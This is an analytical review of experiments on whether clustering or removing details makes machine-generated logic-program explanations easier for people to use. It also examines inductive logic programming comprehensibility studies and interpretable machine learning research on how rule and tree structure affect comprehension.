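None of these results is close to statistically significant, but they don't show that abstraction has no effect. By a standard calculation, which the paper does not include, a comparison with about 35 students on each side has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation, and would often miss a smaller one. The number of students is also slightly uncertain, because the paper lists 49 women and 38 men, which adds up to 87.

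The researchers suspected two problems with their design. Some participants complained in their comments about the word "dangerous", and the default explanations might have been so easy to follow that nobody needed a simpler version. The researchers planned to use a more neutral word and make the explanations more complex, for example by clustering more than two details at a time and adding more irrelevant ones.

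### The experiment with neutral labels

For the 2026 experiment, Saribatur and colleagues recruited paid participants through the online research platform Prolific. They replaced "dangerous" with a different neutral property for each domain: whether a flower has a scent, whether a mushroom is "tolerant" and whether a cactus grows slowly. As before, participants saw two explained examples and six new cases per domain, so each person made 18 decisions. The four kinds of explanation were also the same, but this time the researchers used each participant's answer times to measure cognitive effort.

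A computer identified the details to remove or cluster by checking which ones were χ-irrelevant, where χ was the set of all eight specimens in a domain, including the six test cases. This guaranteed that the abstracted rule gave the right answer on every test question, so the experiment could not show how readers handle a case where an omitted detail matters.

The table lists every group comparison in the paper. The t-value is the size of the difference between two groups divided by the uncertainty in that difference.

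| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All four groups | F = 2.72, p = 0.049 |
| | Clustering higher than default | t = 2.75, p = 0.009 |
| | Both higher than default | t = 2.52, p = 0.016 |
| Answer time | All four groups | F = 6.41, p = 0.001 |
| | Both faster than clustering | t = 3.25, p = 0.017 |
| | Both faster than default | t = 3.23, p = 0.018 |
| Confidence | All four groups | F = 1.58, p = 0.19 |
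| | Removal higher than default | t = 1.71, p = 0.096 |
| | Clustering higher than default | t = 1.84, p = 0.072 |

The paper shows the groups' average accuracy and answer times only in a chart, but the t-values give some idea of the size of the effect. With 19 people in each group, a t-value of 2.75 means the clustering group scored about 0.9 standard deviations above the default group. That is a large difference for such a small change in wording, and small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate effects.

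Abstraction had no significant effect on confidence, and ratings of how useful the explanations were did not differ between the groups. Participants gave an average confidence of 80 out of 100 when they were right and 69 when they were wrong. Saribatur and colleagues take this gap as a sign that people could reliably judge their own accuracy. But 69 is high for wrong answers, and someone relying on the confidence ratings would have trusted many mistakes.

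Participants got 82 percent of positive cases (specimens with the property in question) right, compared with 70 percent of negative cases (F = 9.89, p = 0.002). This gap did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers point to a 1968 finding that negative cases are harder when a rule requires several conditions. Their learning phase may have added to the difficulty. Both explained examples in each domain were positive, so participants never saw an explanation of why a specimen lacked the property.

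### Why the two experiments might disagree

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 71 students, average age 23 | 97 to 99 Prolific users, average age 36 |
| Payment | Course credit | Money |
| Property to judge | "Dangerous" in all three domains | A different neutral property in each domain |
| Printed example | Table and picture | Table only |
| Attention and comprehension checks | None mentioned | Yes |
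| Attributes per domain | Six | Six |

The change of label is the explanation the researchers anticipated. If people call a mushroom dangerous to be on the safe side, their answers depend less on what they learned from the explanation, and any difference between the groups shrinks. Such caution would also produce high accuracy on dangerous specimens and low accuracy on harmless ones. The 2025 paper doesn't give separate figures for the two, so readers can't check for this pattern. The 2026 experiment found the same kind of gap with neutral labels, which suggests caution was at most part of the problem.

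The old label may also have made the rules easier to mix up. The researchers used three domains to reduce proactive interference, in which learning one rule makes it harder to learn the next, but in 2025 all three rules led to the same conclusion, "dangerous". Participants who already had an idea of what a poisonous mushroom looks like could also have judged from the picture and ignored the table.

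There is less evidence that harder explanations made the difference. Both experiments used six attributes, and the one cluster that both papers quote, "water or mud", joins only two details. The rules may have become more complicated, but the 2026 paper does not compare them with the earlier ones. The attention checks could also have helped by excluding people who clicked at random. Because all of these changed together, comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

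The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results may also be due to chance. The kind of explanation accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in participants' accuracy in 2025 and about 8 percent in 2026. The papers don't report these figures, but they follow from the F values and sample sizes. If abstraction had no effect, samples of these sizes would still give about 4 percent and 3 percent on average, so the 2025 result is about what chance would produce and the 2026 result is only moderately higher. Two experiments of this size could easily differ this much even if the true effect was the same in both.

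A larger replication would help, but no other group appears to have run one. Saribatur and colleagues presented the first experiment in September 2025 at KI, the German AI conference. *Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of ASP Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2025), a two-page workshop abstract subtitled "Work in Progress", appeared two months later. The 2026 paper followed and was last revised in April 2026.

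### Does clustering aid understanding?

The accuracy result is only just significant at the 0.05 level. With four groups and 97 people, F has to reach about 2.70, and it was 2.72. One or two participants more or fewer could have made it non-significant. The number of participants is also unclear. The paper states that 103 people completed the survey and that the researchers excluded five, which leaves 98. It gives the final sample as 99, but the four groups add up to 97, and so do the 64 women, 32 men and one other participant.

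The paper also reports no correction for comparing several pairs of groups, and its p-values appear unadjusted, since a t-value of 2.75 between two groups of 19 gives p = 0.009 without any adjustment. Four groups make six pairs, and the more pairs researchers test, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0083 for six tests. The two accuracy comparisons, with p-values of 0.009 and 0.016, would not be significant at that threshold.

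A more lenient threshold is defensible. The researchers asked whether abstracted explanations improve accuracy, which takes only three comparisons, one between each abstracted group and the default. The threshold would then be 0.0167, and both results would pass. So the evidence that clustered explanations help is suggestive, but its strength depends on how many comparisons the threshold accounts for, which the researchers would have had to decide before seeing the data.

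Even on the lenient standard, the results do not show that clustering helps more than removal, because the paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between those two groups. Clustering beat the default and removal didn't, but this can happen even when the two groups' scores are close, especially with only 15 people in the removal group. The difference between this group and the 19 people in the default group would have to be about one standard deviation for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The researchers write that removal did not hurt accuracy, but the group was too small to rule out either a moderate loss or a moderate gain.

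Clustering simplifies an explanation, but it also gives people more information about the rule, which could have improved their accuracy. The default explanation for a flower in water leaves out mud, just as the one for the train traveller left out planes. If the test then includes a flower in mud, people who read "water or mud" know what to do, while people who read the default explanation have to guess, unless one of their two examples happened to live in mud.

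Saribatur and colleagues suggest instead that clusters gave readers a better-organised picture of the rule, even though the explanations listed the details without naming the category. To test between the two accounts, one could add a line to the default explanation saying that mud also counts. If readers did as well with that version as with the clustered one, the extra information would be enough to explain the gain.

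In the cactus domain, the default explanation includes the line "no leaf-like shape, since flattened-padded shape". Readers can infer from this that only leaf-like cacti fail the condition, so clustering the other two shapes would add very little. If information is what matters, clustering should have helped more with flowers than with cacti. The researchers found that the domain had no effect and combined the results, but they don't report whether the benefit of clustering varied by domain, which the existing data might show.

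### Does removal reduce effort?

The evidence is stronger for speed than for accuracy. The overall p-value for speed is well below 0.05, and the researchers compared pairs of groups with the Games-Howell test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons. The group with both changes was also more accurate than the default group, so its members did not gain speed by being careless.

The evidence supports a limited claim, that removing irrelevant details speeds up later decisions when the remaining details are clustered. People whose explanations were clustered and had irrelevant details removed were faster than people whose explanations were only clustered, and removal was the only difference between the two groups. The evidence doesn't show that removal works by itself, because Saribatur and colleagues do not list the removal group as significantly faster than the default group.

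The researchers describe removal as the "primary engine" of speed and its combination with clustering as synergetic. Synergy would mean that removal saves more time with clustering than without it, which is an interaction. They tested for interaction in 2025, but in 2026 they analyzed the four explanations as four separate groups, which doesn't test for it. An analysis like the earlier one would also have made better use of an unevenly divided sample, by comparing all 59 people whose explanations left something out with the 38 whose explanations didn't.

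Eiter and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with the experiment, summarise the result as showing that clustering details helps understanding and removing them reduces cognitive effort. But the answer times cover only the decisions, not the reading, so a designer can't use them to tell how much reading effort is saved by removing details.

People may have answered faster because they had learned a shorter rule. Someone who remembers four conditions has less to check than someone who remembers six. If so, any other way of teaching them the shorter rule should have worked equally well.

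### Uneven groups and missing participants

After exclusions, the default and clustering groups had 19 people each, the removal group had 15, and the group with both changes had 44. If each person had an equal chance of ending up in any group, the expected size would be about 24 per group. A chi-square test, which measures how far counts are from their expected values, gives 21.9 with 3 degrees of freedom. Equal assignment would produce an imbalance this large only about 7 times in 100,000. The researchers attribute the uneven sizes to their real-time random assignment and don't report such a test, but chance is a very unlikely explanation.

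Uneven group sizes make an experiment less sensitive but don't bias it, though whatever caused them might. Of the 157 people who began the survey, 54 did not finish, and the paper does not report how many of them were in each group. If people gave up more often when their explanations were long, the default group would be left with the more patient participants, while the group with both changes would also include people in a hurry. This could partly explain why the group with both changes answered faster.

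Dropout alone is unlikely to explain the uneven group sizes. An even split of 157 people would put about 39 in each group, but 44 remained in the largest one. That group would have had to start out slightly too large and then lose almost nobody, while the others lost about half their members. A fault in how the survey software assigned people seems more likely. If the fault was unrelated to who the participants were, the only harm would be that three of the groups were small.

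The researchers did check that the groups had similar distributions of age, gender and self-reported knowledge of computer science. This is reassuring, but the groups could still have differed in patience or motivation. The numbers of people who started and finished in each group would be more useful, and the survey software would normally have recorded them.

### The cactus that has "few spines"

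The 2026 paper includes the full program for one domain, which determines whether a cactus grows slowly:

```
adaptive(X)   ← arms(X, C), height(X, short).
slowGrowth(X) ← adaptive(X), spines(X, C), flower(X, yes),
                -shape(X, leaflike), stem(X, thick).
```

Capital letters are variables. X stands for the cactus, and C stands for any value. The condition *arms(X, C)* holds if the table has any entry for arms, such as "many", and *spines(X, C)* works the same way. The minus sign means "not", and a cactus counts as not leaf-like if it is cylindrical or padded.

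For one slow-growing cactus, the default explanation states that it grows slowly "because all of the following attributes apply" and then lists all six attributes in the table. The list does not match what the rule requires:

| Attribute | Default explanation | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Many | Any value |
| Spines | Few | Any value |
| Height | Short | Short |
| Shape | Not leaf-like, since flattened-padded | Not leaf-like |
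| Flowers | Yes | Yes |
| Stem | Thick | Thick |

Every line of the explanation is true of this cactus, but a reader would naturally conclude that a slow-growing cactus must have few spines and many arms. The rule classifies a short, cylindrical cactus with flowers, a thick stem and lots of spines as slow-growing, but that reader would say it isn't.

The error arises because the trace records what happened with one particular cactus, so it has a value where the rule has a variable. A reader could recover the rule by comparing the two explained examples if the other cactus had many spines. It may well have, since the researchers spread the attribute values evenly over the specimens, but they print only one of the two explanations. Even if it did, the reader would have to notice that the two explanations give different values for spines, although both contain the words "all of the following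 attributes apply".

Removal deletes both misleading lines, so in this domain the default explanation suggested two false conditions and the shorter one didn't. If removal had clearly improved accuracy, it would have been hard to tell whether the improvement came from the shorter length or from the absence of false conditions. An explanation with the line "any number of spines" would separate the two effects, since it is as long as the default but doesn't mislead.

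Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy, and unnecessary conditions don't seem to have caused most of the errors. Believing an unnecessary condition makes a person's rule too strict, so they reject specimens they should accept, while forgetting a condition makes it too loose, so they accept specimens they should reject. Participants wrongly rejected 18 percent of the positive cases and wrongly accepted 30 percent of the negative ones, which is more consistent with forgetting or a general tendency to answer yes. Unnecessary conditions may still have affected the default group in particular, where they would lead to errors on positive cases. The researchers found no significant interaction between the kind of case and the kind of explanation, but with groups this small they could have missed one.

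### Was removal too little help, or the wrong kind?

Saribatur and colleagues propose two reasons why removing details did not improve accuracy. The first is that the default explanations were already simple enough that shortening them gave no benefit. They had suspected the same in 2025, and they cite earlier work suggesting that explanations help only with tasks of intermediate complexity.

The accuracy figures count against the simplest version of this idea. Participants got 76 percent right across positive and negative cases, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, so they had plenty of room to improve. But the threshold might concern how much people can take in, not how well they score. Six conditions may be few enough to remember, and the errors may have had other causes, such as inattention or not knowing that mud counts. The researchers plan to vary the complexity of the default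 explanation. If they are right, removing irrelevant details should start to improve accuracy as the explanations get longer.

Their other explanation is that removal may capture specificity rather than abstraction, a distinction that comes from research on word meaning. In *On abstraction*, Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020) note that people use "abstract" in two senses. "Theory" is abstract because nobody can see or touch one, whereas "furniture" is abstract only in being more general than "table". They compared concreteness ratings for 13,518 English nouns with each noun's position in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and found only a moderate correlation.

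Removal and clustering both concern the second sense, how general a description is. Removal makes a rule more general because a rule with fewer conditions covers more flowers. But in the flower example, removal also drops the spiky leaves that the listed flowers share and keeps the features that tell them apart, which the researchers compare to eye colour in Siamese cats.

Removing the spikes is close to the opposite of what psychologists usually mean by abstraction, because it discards a similarity and keeps the differences. *Beyond concreteness* (2025) quotes a definition, endorsed by 54 researchers, in which people form general ideas by "extracting similarities and general tendencies" from experience, language or other concepts. Clustering fits this definition well because it groups water and mud by what they have in common. A participant who has just seen two scented flowers, both with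 spiky leaves, might reasonably suspect that the spikes matter, and the shortened explanation omits them without indicating that they are irrelevant. The experimenters think this may have been unclear to participants and kept them from generalising to new cases.

In experiments with Italian words, *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task* (Lamarra, Villani and Bolognesi, 2025) found that people respond faster to specific words than to general ones, although some earlier studies had found the reverse. This effect can't account for the faster answers in any simple way, because all four groups looked at the same tables with the same words during the test and differed only in what they remembered from the explanations.

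The specificity account also fits the spiky leaves better than it fits the cactus. Spines and arms are irrelevant to slow growth because the rule accepts any value for them, not because all the cacti share the same value. Removing them is much closer to ordinary abstraction, since a reader can see that cacti with different numbers of spines have something in common. The researchers plan to investigate whether χ-irrelevance captures specificity, and they could do so by comparing the two kinds of removal. If their account is right, people should generalise more easily when the removed detail varies without affecting the answer than when every specimen shares it.

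## When does a machine-learned rule help a person, and when does it harm?

The abstraction experiments continue earlier research on rules that computers learn from examples. Ute Schmid, who co-wrote the paper on the 2026 experiment, had previously tested with Stephen Muggleton and others whether people could use such rules. On one task, participants did far better once they had seen the learned rule. On another, people who received explanations of a rule appear to have done worse than people who received none.

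The researchers used inductive logic programming (ILP). An ILP system starts with known facts and positive and negative examples of a relation. It searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. The result is a logic program, which people can at least read. Muggleton and colleagues describe three criteria for machine learning systems that Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. Ultra-strong machine learning requires the system to teach its rule to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the examples.

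### Shortening a program by inventing a concept

A system that has to learn "grandparent" from facts about fathers and mothers needs four rules, one for each combination:

```
p(A,C) ← father(A,B), father(B,C).
p(A,C) ← father(A,B), mother(B,C).
p(A,C) ← mother(A,B), father(B,C).
p(A,C) ← mother(A,B), mother(B,C).
```

Capital letters stand for people, and p is the relation to learn. Some ILP systems can shorten such a program by predicate invention, which means defining an intermediate concept that the facts don't mention:

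```
p(A,C)  ← p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
p1(A,B) ← father(A,B).
p1(A,B) ← mother(A,B).
```

The new concept, p1, means "parent", although the system doesn't give it that name. It groups fathers with mothers much as "water or mud" groups two habitats. Unlike clustering, predicate invention keeps the difference between fathers and mothers, using two extra rules. The new concept therefore saves space only if the program uses it often enough to offset those rules.

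In 2017, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested whether programs with an invented concept were easier to understand. They measured a program's length by counting its relation names and variables, which gives these totals for the four family relations in their experiment:

| Relation | Length without p1 | Length with p1 |
|---|---|---|
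| Grandfather | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 |

The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each student saw two of the programs with p1 and two without. Some read rules about fathers and mothers, while others read the same rules with the meaningless names q1 and q2. For each program, the students answered seven questions about who stood in the relation p to whom. They also had to say what p meant, either before or after the seven questions.

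Compression had little clear effect. For great-grandparent, where p1 cuts the program's length by three quarters, students with the shorter program scored about 1.6 points higher out of 7, but only among those who saw meaningless names and did the naming afterwards. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09). However, the design split 78 students into eight combinations of conditions, about ten in each, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large benefit. Muggleton and colleagues published the same experiment again in 2018, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

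Familiar names seemed to matter at least as much as length. Students who read "father" and "mother" had higher average scores on all four programs, but the difference was significant only for the grandfather program (1.55 points, p = 0.03).

### Does a grouped detail need a name?

Students who worked out what the relation p meant also answered more questions correctly. On the ancestor program, the 32 who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for the 39 who named it incorrectly, often with something too general such as "related". But asking students to name the relation first did not generally raise their scores. Understanding the program probably helps students both name the relation and answer questions about it. Readers seem to look for names on their own. In the pilot, some students wrote names next to p and p1 before answering, though the instructions asked for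 names only afterwards.

The clusters in the ASP experiments were unnamed lists. *Words do not just label concepts* (Rissman and Lupyan, 2024) compared three ways of conveying a category. English speakers listed members of a category after seeing its label ("animals"), a few examples ("dog, cat, mouse") or a definition ("living creatures that roam the Earth"). People who saw the label gave more typical members. This advantage varied by category and was larger for appetizers than for animals.

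In their earlier experiment, *Lions, tigers and bears*, Rissman and Lupyan (2021) asked some of their 174 participants to name six members of a category such as vehicles. Others saw the first three answers without the label and added three more. Raters judged how typical the last three answers were on a scale from 1 to 8, and those from people who had seen the label scored 0.24 points higher. This effect is small, but it arose even though everyone knew the word "vehicles" and could have thought of it themselves.

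These participants had to extend a list, whereas a reader of "water or mud" only has to check whether a flower's habitat is in a cluster that is already complete. A label such as "wet habitat" is easier to remember than a long list, but it could make checking harder, because readers would have to decide for themselves whether it includes a damp forest. In the computational model in Ivanova and Hofer's *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, a label speeds up learning if the assumptions it brings fit the true category and slows it down if they don't.

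A name is therefore most useful when an ordinary word covers exactly the members of the cluster, as "parent" does for fathers and mothers. Sometimes there is no such word, or only some readers have one. *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* gives the example of "beverage", which has no common equivalent in Chinese, which uses separate words for alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. Then a short list is safer than an invented name like p1, which readers must learn before they can use it.

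Names for individual features may matter more than a name for the category. In *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning (2023)*, 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six learned categories based on features that were easy to name, such as red, or hard to name, such as mauve. Both adults and children learned better when the features were easy to name, by about one standard deviation for adults and half of one for children. The researchers propose that words let people form compact hypotheses about what belongs in a category.

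### Applying a rule that people could not discover

In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent rule as chemistry. They gave 43 students a list of reactions between made-up substances, each of type q1 or q2, and a few pairs of substances, some "exothermic" and some not. A pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row, of either type, lead from one substance to the other.

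Before seeing any learned rules, 22 of the students tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote an answer, and only one was correct. One wrong answer was that a q2 reaction must come first and a q1 reaction second, which is just one of the four possible combinations. The researchers excluded the student who had found the rule, and the rest of this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After they saw the rules that an ILP system called Metagol had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24 (p < 0.001). The other 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

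The researchers call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. Part of the improvement, however, may reflect a greater willingness to answer. Guessing every answer would have given an average of 3, so the students who averaged 1.76 must often have chosen "don't know". But the comparison between groups also favours the rules. By a standard calculation, the difference between 4.33 and 1.76 is far too large to be due to chance, and the students who averaged 4.33 had not practised on the questions.

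The rules that helped these students were not abstracted. Metagol's program listed all four combinations of q1 and q2 without inventing a concept, so the experiment did not test whether a shorter version would have worked better. A follow-up could give some students the four rules and others a version with "either reaction" as a single concept. This would test compression on an unfamiliar rule, whereas the family programs all described relations that readers already knew.

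### When an explanation counts as harmful

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as a difference in accuracy:

effect = accuracy after examples with explanations − accuracy after examples alone

An explanation is beneficial if people are more accurate on new cases after studying examples with it than after studying the same examples alone, and harmful if they are less accurate. If people get 70 percent of new cases right after studying examples alone and 60 percent right after studying the same examples with explanations, the explanations are harmful, even if every sentence in them is true.

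The ASP experiments can't detect whether an explanation harms people compared with having none, because all four groups received one. Clustering might have improved on a default explanation that was itself worse than none.

Ai and colleagues propose a cognitive window to predict when explanations will help. It consists of two limits, one on how hard a rule is to learn and the other on how much work it takes to apply.

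### The limit on learning

Ai and colleagues treat a learner as someone searching through possible programs for the right one. They assume that people can search only so many programs, and they express the limit as

B = mⁿ p^((1+j)n)

Here n is the largest number of rules that everyone in a given group can understand. Each rule follows one of m templates, which fix its form but leave the names of the relations blank. A rule has one conclusion and at most j conditions, so its template has up to 1 + j blanks, and any of p relations can fill each one.

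In the game studied, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each rule has 4 × 2³ = 32 possible forms. Two rules give 32² = 1,024 possible programs, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. The first part of the conjecture predicts that explaining a rule will do harm if its search space is larger than B.

Participants in the experiment saw explanations of particular moves, not general rules to memorise, and had to work out the strategy behind them. This involved some search, which is a reason to count the possible programs. The limit is less plausible for an explanation that states the whole rule, because it already supplies the right program.

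### The cost of applying a rule

For the second limit, Ai and colleagues count the symbols that a computer handles when it applies a program to a question. A variable costs 1, and so does the final "true" or "false". A constant costs 1 for each of its characters. A statement costs 1 for its name plus the cost of everything in its brackets. The cognitive cost of program P on question q is the sum

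Cog(P, q) = Σ C(t)

where C(t) is the cost of each item t that the computer evaluates along the way.

Their example is a single move in noughts and crosses, where "e" marks an empty square:

```
x x o         x x o
e x e   →     e x e
o e o         o x o
```

X wins by completing the middle column. A board costs 10, which is 1 for its name and 9 for its squares.

| Item | How the cost adds up | Cost |
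|---|---|---|
| The question: which board can follow this one? | 1 for "move", 10 for the board, 1 for the unknown new board | 12 |
| The answer: this board can follow it | 1 for "move", 10 for each of the two boards | 21 |
| "True" | | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

According to the conjecture, an explanation should bring no benefit if applying the explained rule takes at least as much cognitive effort as solving the problem with as little extra knowledge as possible.

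The formula is easy to calculate, but it can be a poor measure of human effort. Most people see a board as a pattern rather than nine separate symbols. The formula also leaves out the work involved in any concept that the program treats as basic. One such concept is a pair, which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The formula gives a value of 13 for checking that X has two pairs, including 10 for the board, although a beginner would have to look along eight lines to find them. That value is realistic only for someone who can already spot pairs at a glance.

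Both kinds of abstraction should make a program easier by these measures. Clustering water with mud gives people one rule to learn instead of two, and a rule takes less effort to apply without the condition about spiky leaves. The 2026 results only partly fit this prediction.

### The game experiments

Ai and colleagues used noughts and crosses at three levels of difficulty. To win in one move, a player completes a line. To win in two, the player makes two pairs at once while the opponent has none, so the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player first makes a single pair, which forces the opponent to block, and then makes two pairs. An ILP system called MIPlain learned these strategies after the researchers gave it the concept of a pair.

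Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on British undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, found no consistent effect of explanations. The researchers suspected that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by taking three territories on one island or three with the same resource. Its moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but players can no longer see the winning lines.

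Players chose moves in 15 positions, trained on 9 more, and were then tested on rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone saw which moves were correct, and half also received text and pictures that used MIPlain's strategy to explain why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't. The main analysis covered 58 online workers whose scores before training were close to average, with 29 in each group.

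| Positions | Position relative to the window | Result for the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Rule no cheaper to apply than the basic solution | No better than the unaided group |
| Win in two moves | Within both limits | Better than the unaided group (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Seven rules, above the limit on learning | Performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

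The researchers attribute the harm to people learning only part of the three-move strategy. For example, a player who remembers "make a pair" but forgets what to do after the opponent blocks will make threats that don't lead to a win. A player without explanations might look at the whole board instead.

This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that a correct explanation can make people worse at a task, but it comes from one group of 29. The abstract describes the harm as a comparison with unaided learning. The results section states only that the group's performance fell, and leaves unclear whether the p-value compares the group with its own earlier scores or with the unaided group. If the unaided group also got worse, for example because everyone was tired, the fall alone would not show that the explanations caused it. The result for two moves is also less secure because a Bonferroni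 correction for the three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold to 0.0167.

The student sample was too small to show whether the explanations helped or harmed performance. The performance analysis included only nine of the students, seven with explanations and two without, and any decline was not significant.

### Were the limits tested?

The evidence for the limit on learning is partly circular. Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe their strategies in writing. They estimated that online workers could handle two rules and students four, based on how much of the three-move strategy people could describe. They then said that the same strategy, which has seven rules, exceeded the limit, and took the drop in performance as confirmation. The written answers suggest that the strategy was hard to learn, since none gave a high-quality account of it. But the answers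 can't show that people fail because a strategy has too many rules. Winning in three moves also requires more planning ahead than winning in two, and that alone could cause mistakes.

The evidence for the limit on cognitive effort comes mainly from the one-move positions, where explanations made no significant difference. The researchers count this as confirmation, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a modest benefit. The conjecture gives conditions under which explanations should fail but no firm prediction for rules inside the window, so the improvement on two-move positions is compatible with the theory but does not follow from it.

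### Teaching the simpler concept first

If a strategy is too long to learn at once, teaching part of it first might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, which sorts by repeatedly combining short sorted rows into longer ones. The sorting program can use merging as a concept, just as the grandparent program uses p1. Already knowing how to merge reduces the number of rules a learner still needs in order to sort from five to three.

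Online workers sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance to compare two at a time. Half learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned sorting first. Some in each half also received explanations of merging, based on rules that an ILP system had learned. The researchers analysed 79 of the 124 participants, leaving out those whose scores on a reasoning test were far from the average.

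People who learned merging before sorting scored higher on the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = .001). This effect is hard to interpret because the final test was always on sorting. The merging-first group had just finished their sorting training, while the others had studied merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that people may simply remember recent material better. Explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting scores.

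The researchers also matched people's comparisons with 24 sorting algorithms to see whether their strategies changed. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and received explanations, 7 used something like quick sort in training and 13 did in the test. Quick sort divides the items into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen one. Answers that followed this strategy scored higher than the group's other answers (0.83 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.043). The researchers conclude that explanations and a good teaching order together led people to an efficient strategy.

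That conclusion has weaker support than the result for order. The researchers highlighted a different algorithm in each group, choosing the one whose use had grown most, which makes chance findings more likely. The group that learned sorting first and received no explanations also had a similar pattern. Its use of insertion sort, which puts each new item into its place in a sorted row, rose from 7 to 18 of its 19 members, and their insertion-sort answers scored higher than their other answers (0.88 against 0.64).

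In the 2022 paper, Ai and colleagues still call both limits conjectures. They had predicted that explanations would not improve merging, because the learned rules took no less effort to apply than the basic solution, and they count the lack of a significant effect as support. But a poorly written explanation, or one that participants ignored, would have produced the same result. A stronger test would estimate the limit on the number of rules from one group, then teach a second group strategies just below and just above it that require equal planning ahead. If explanations began to do harm at the predicted number of rules, the result would be much harder to attribute to something else.

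## Which features of an explanation make it slow or hard to use?

Size alone seems to be a poor guide to how much effort an explanation takes, although the cognitive window measures effort that way. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, which aims to build models whose predictions people can follow, have tested this by varying the size and layout of explanations. In one set of experiments, an extra line took readers about a second, while an extra concept that they had to work through took about six.

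Most of these experiments kept the explanation on screen while people answered, so the recorded times cover both reading and applying it, and participants had nothing to memorise. In the ASP experiments, people answered from memory, so the same change to an explanation could have a different effect.

### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rules about the tastes of imaginary aliens. According to one rule, an alien that is calm, or nodding while the weather is sunny, wants either spices or vegetables with grains. A parallel version used symptoms and medicines. Participants chose a suitable recommendation, checked a recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict. Each question had a new alien and new rules, so participants could not reuse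 an earlier answer.

The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the results from 367 of them. Most of the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer after each change to the rules.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
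|---|---|---|
| One more line (range: 2 to 10) | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in each line's conclusion (2 to 5) | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept (1 to 5) | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Defining the concepts on separate lines | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more appearance of each condition (2 to 5) | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Intermediate concepts had significant effects in both versions, while repeated conditions had no significant effects in either. After correction for the number of tests, the two length effects were significant in only one version. The paper's tables show that this was the medicines version, although its text refers to the recipes version instead.

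Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry more about new concepts than about repetition, which earlier work had tried to minimise. But their comparison of concepts with lines was uneven, because participants could scan past a line that didn't apply but needed every concept to reach the answer. Each new concept therefore added a reasoning step as well as text, and the problem would require that step however the rules were laid out. The ranking was also different in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on the project, where extra lines caused the biggest delays.

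The cost of separate definitions is easier to interpret, because the reasoning stays the same and only the presentation changes. In terms of the flower example, a rule can spell out a concept where it is needed:

```
(water or mud) and large head → scent
```

Or it can define the concept first and then use its name:

```
water or mud               → needs water
needs water and large head → scent
```

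Participants were faster when the rules spelled a concept out than when they named it and defined it on a separate line, even though spelling it out made the lines longer. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that a definition makes the rules harder to scan because the reader has to find two lines instead of one. Each named concept also appeared only twice in the rules, so defining it saved little repetition. A definition might help in a program like the one for great-grandparents, where the concept of a parent replaces many rules, but Schmid and colleagues found no clear benefit there either.

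None of this tests whether people do better without irrelevant detail. Cutting an explanation from ten lines to two would save a reader about nine seconds, but it would remove the alien's preferences in other situations, so the reader couldn't answer later questions about them.

### Large trees and long paths

The size of an explanation matters less when a reader needs only part of it. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people up to 98 questions about decision trees that sorted animals into groups such as mammals and reptiles. The reader of a decision tree starts at the top and answers a question at each branching point until they reach an endpoint, which gives the classification. The trees had 3 to 11 endpoints.

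The best predictor of answering time was how far down the tree a person had to go. When people had to classify an animal, going one level deeper significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons and had no effect on accuracy. Larger trees also slowed people down, but less strongly. A designer who wants to save time should therefore put common cases near the top, even if this doesn't make the tree smaller.

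A rule trace shows only the path that led to the conclusion, so the reader has no unused branches to scan but also learns nothing about them.

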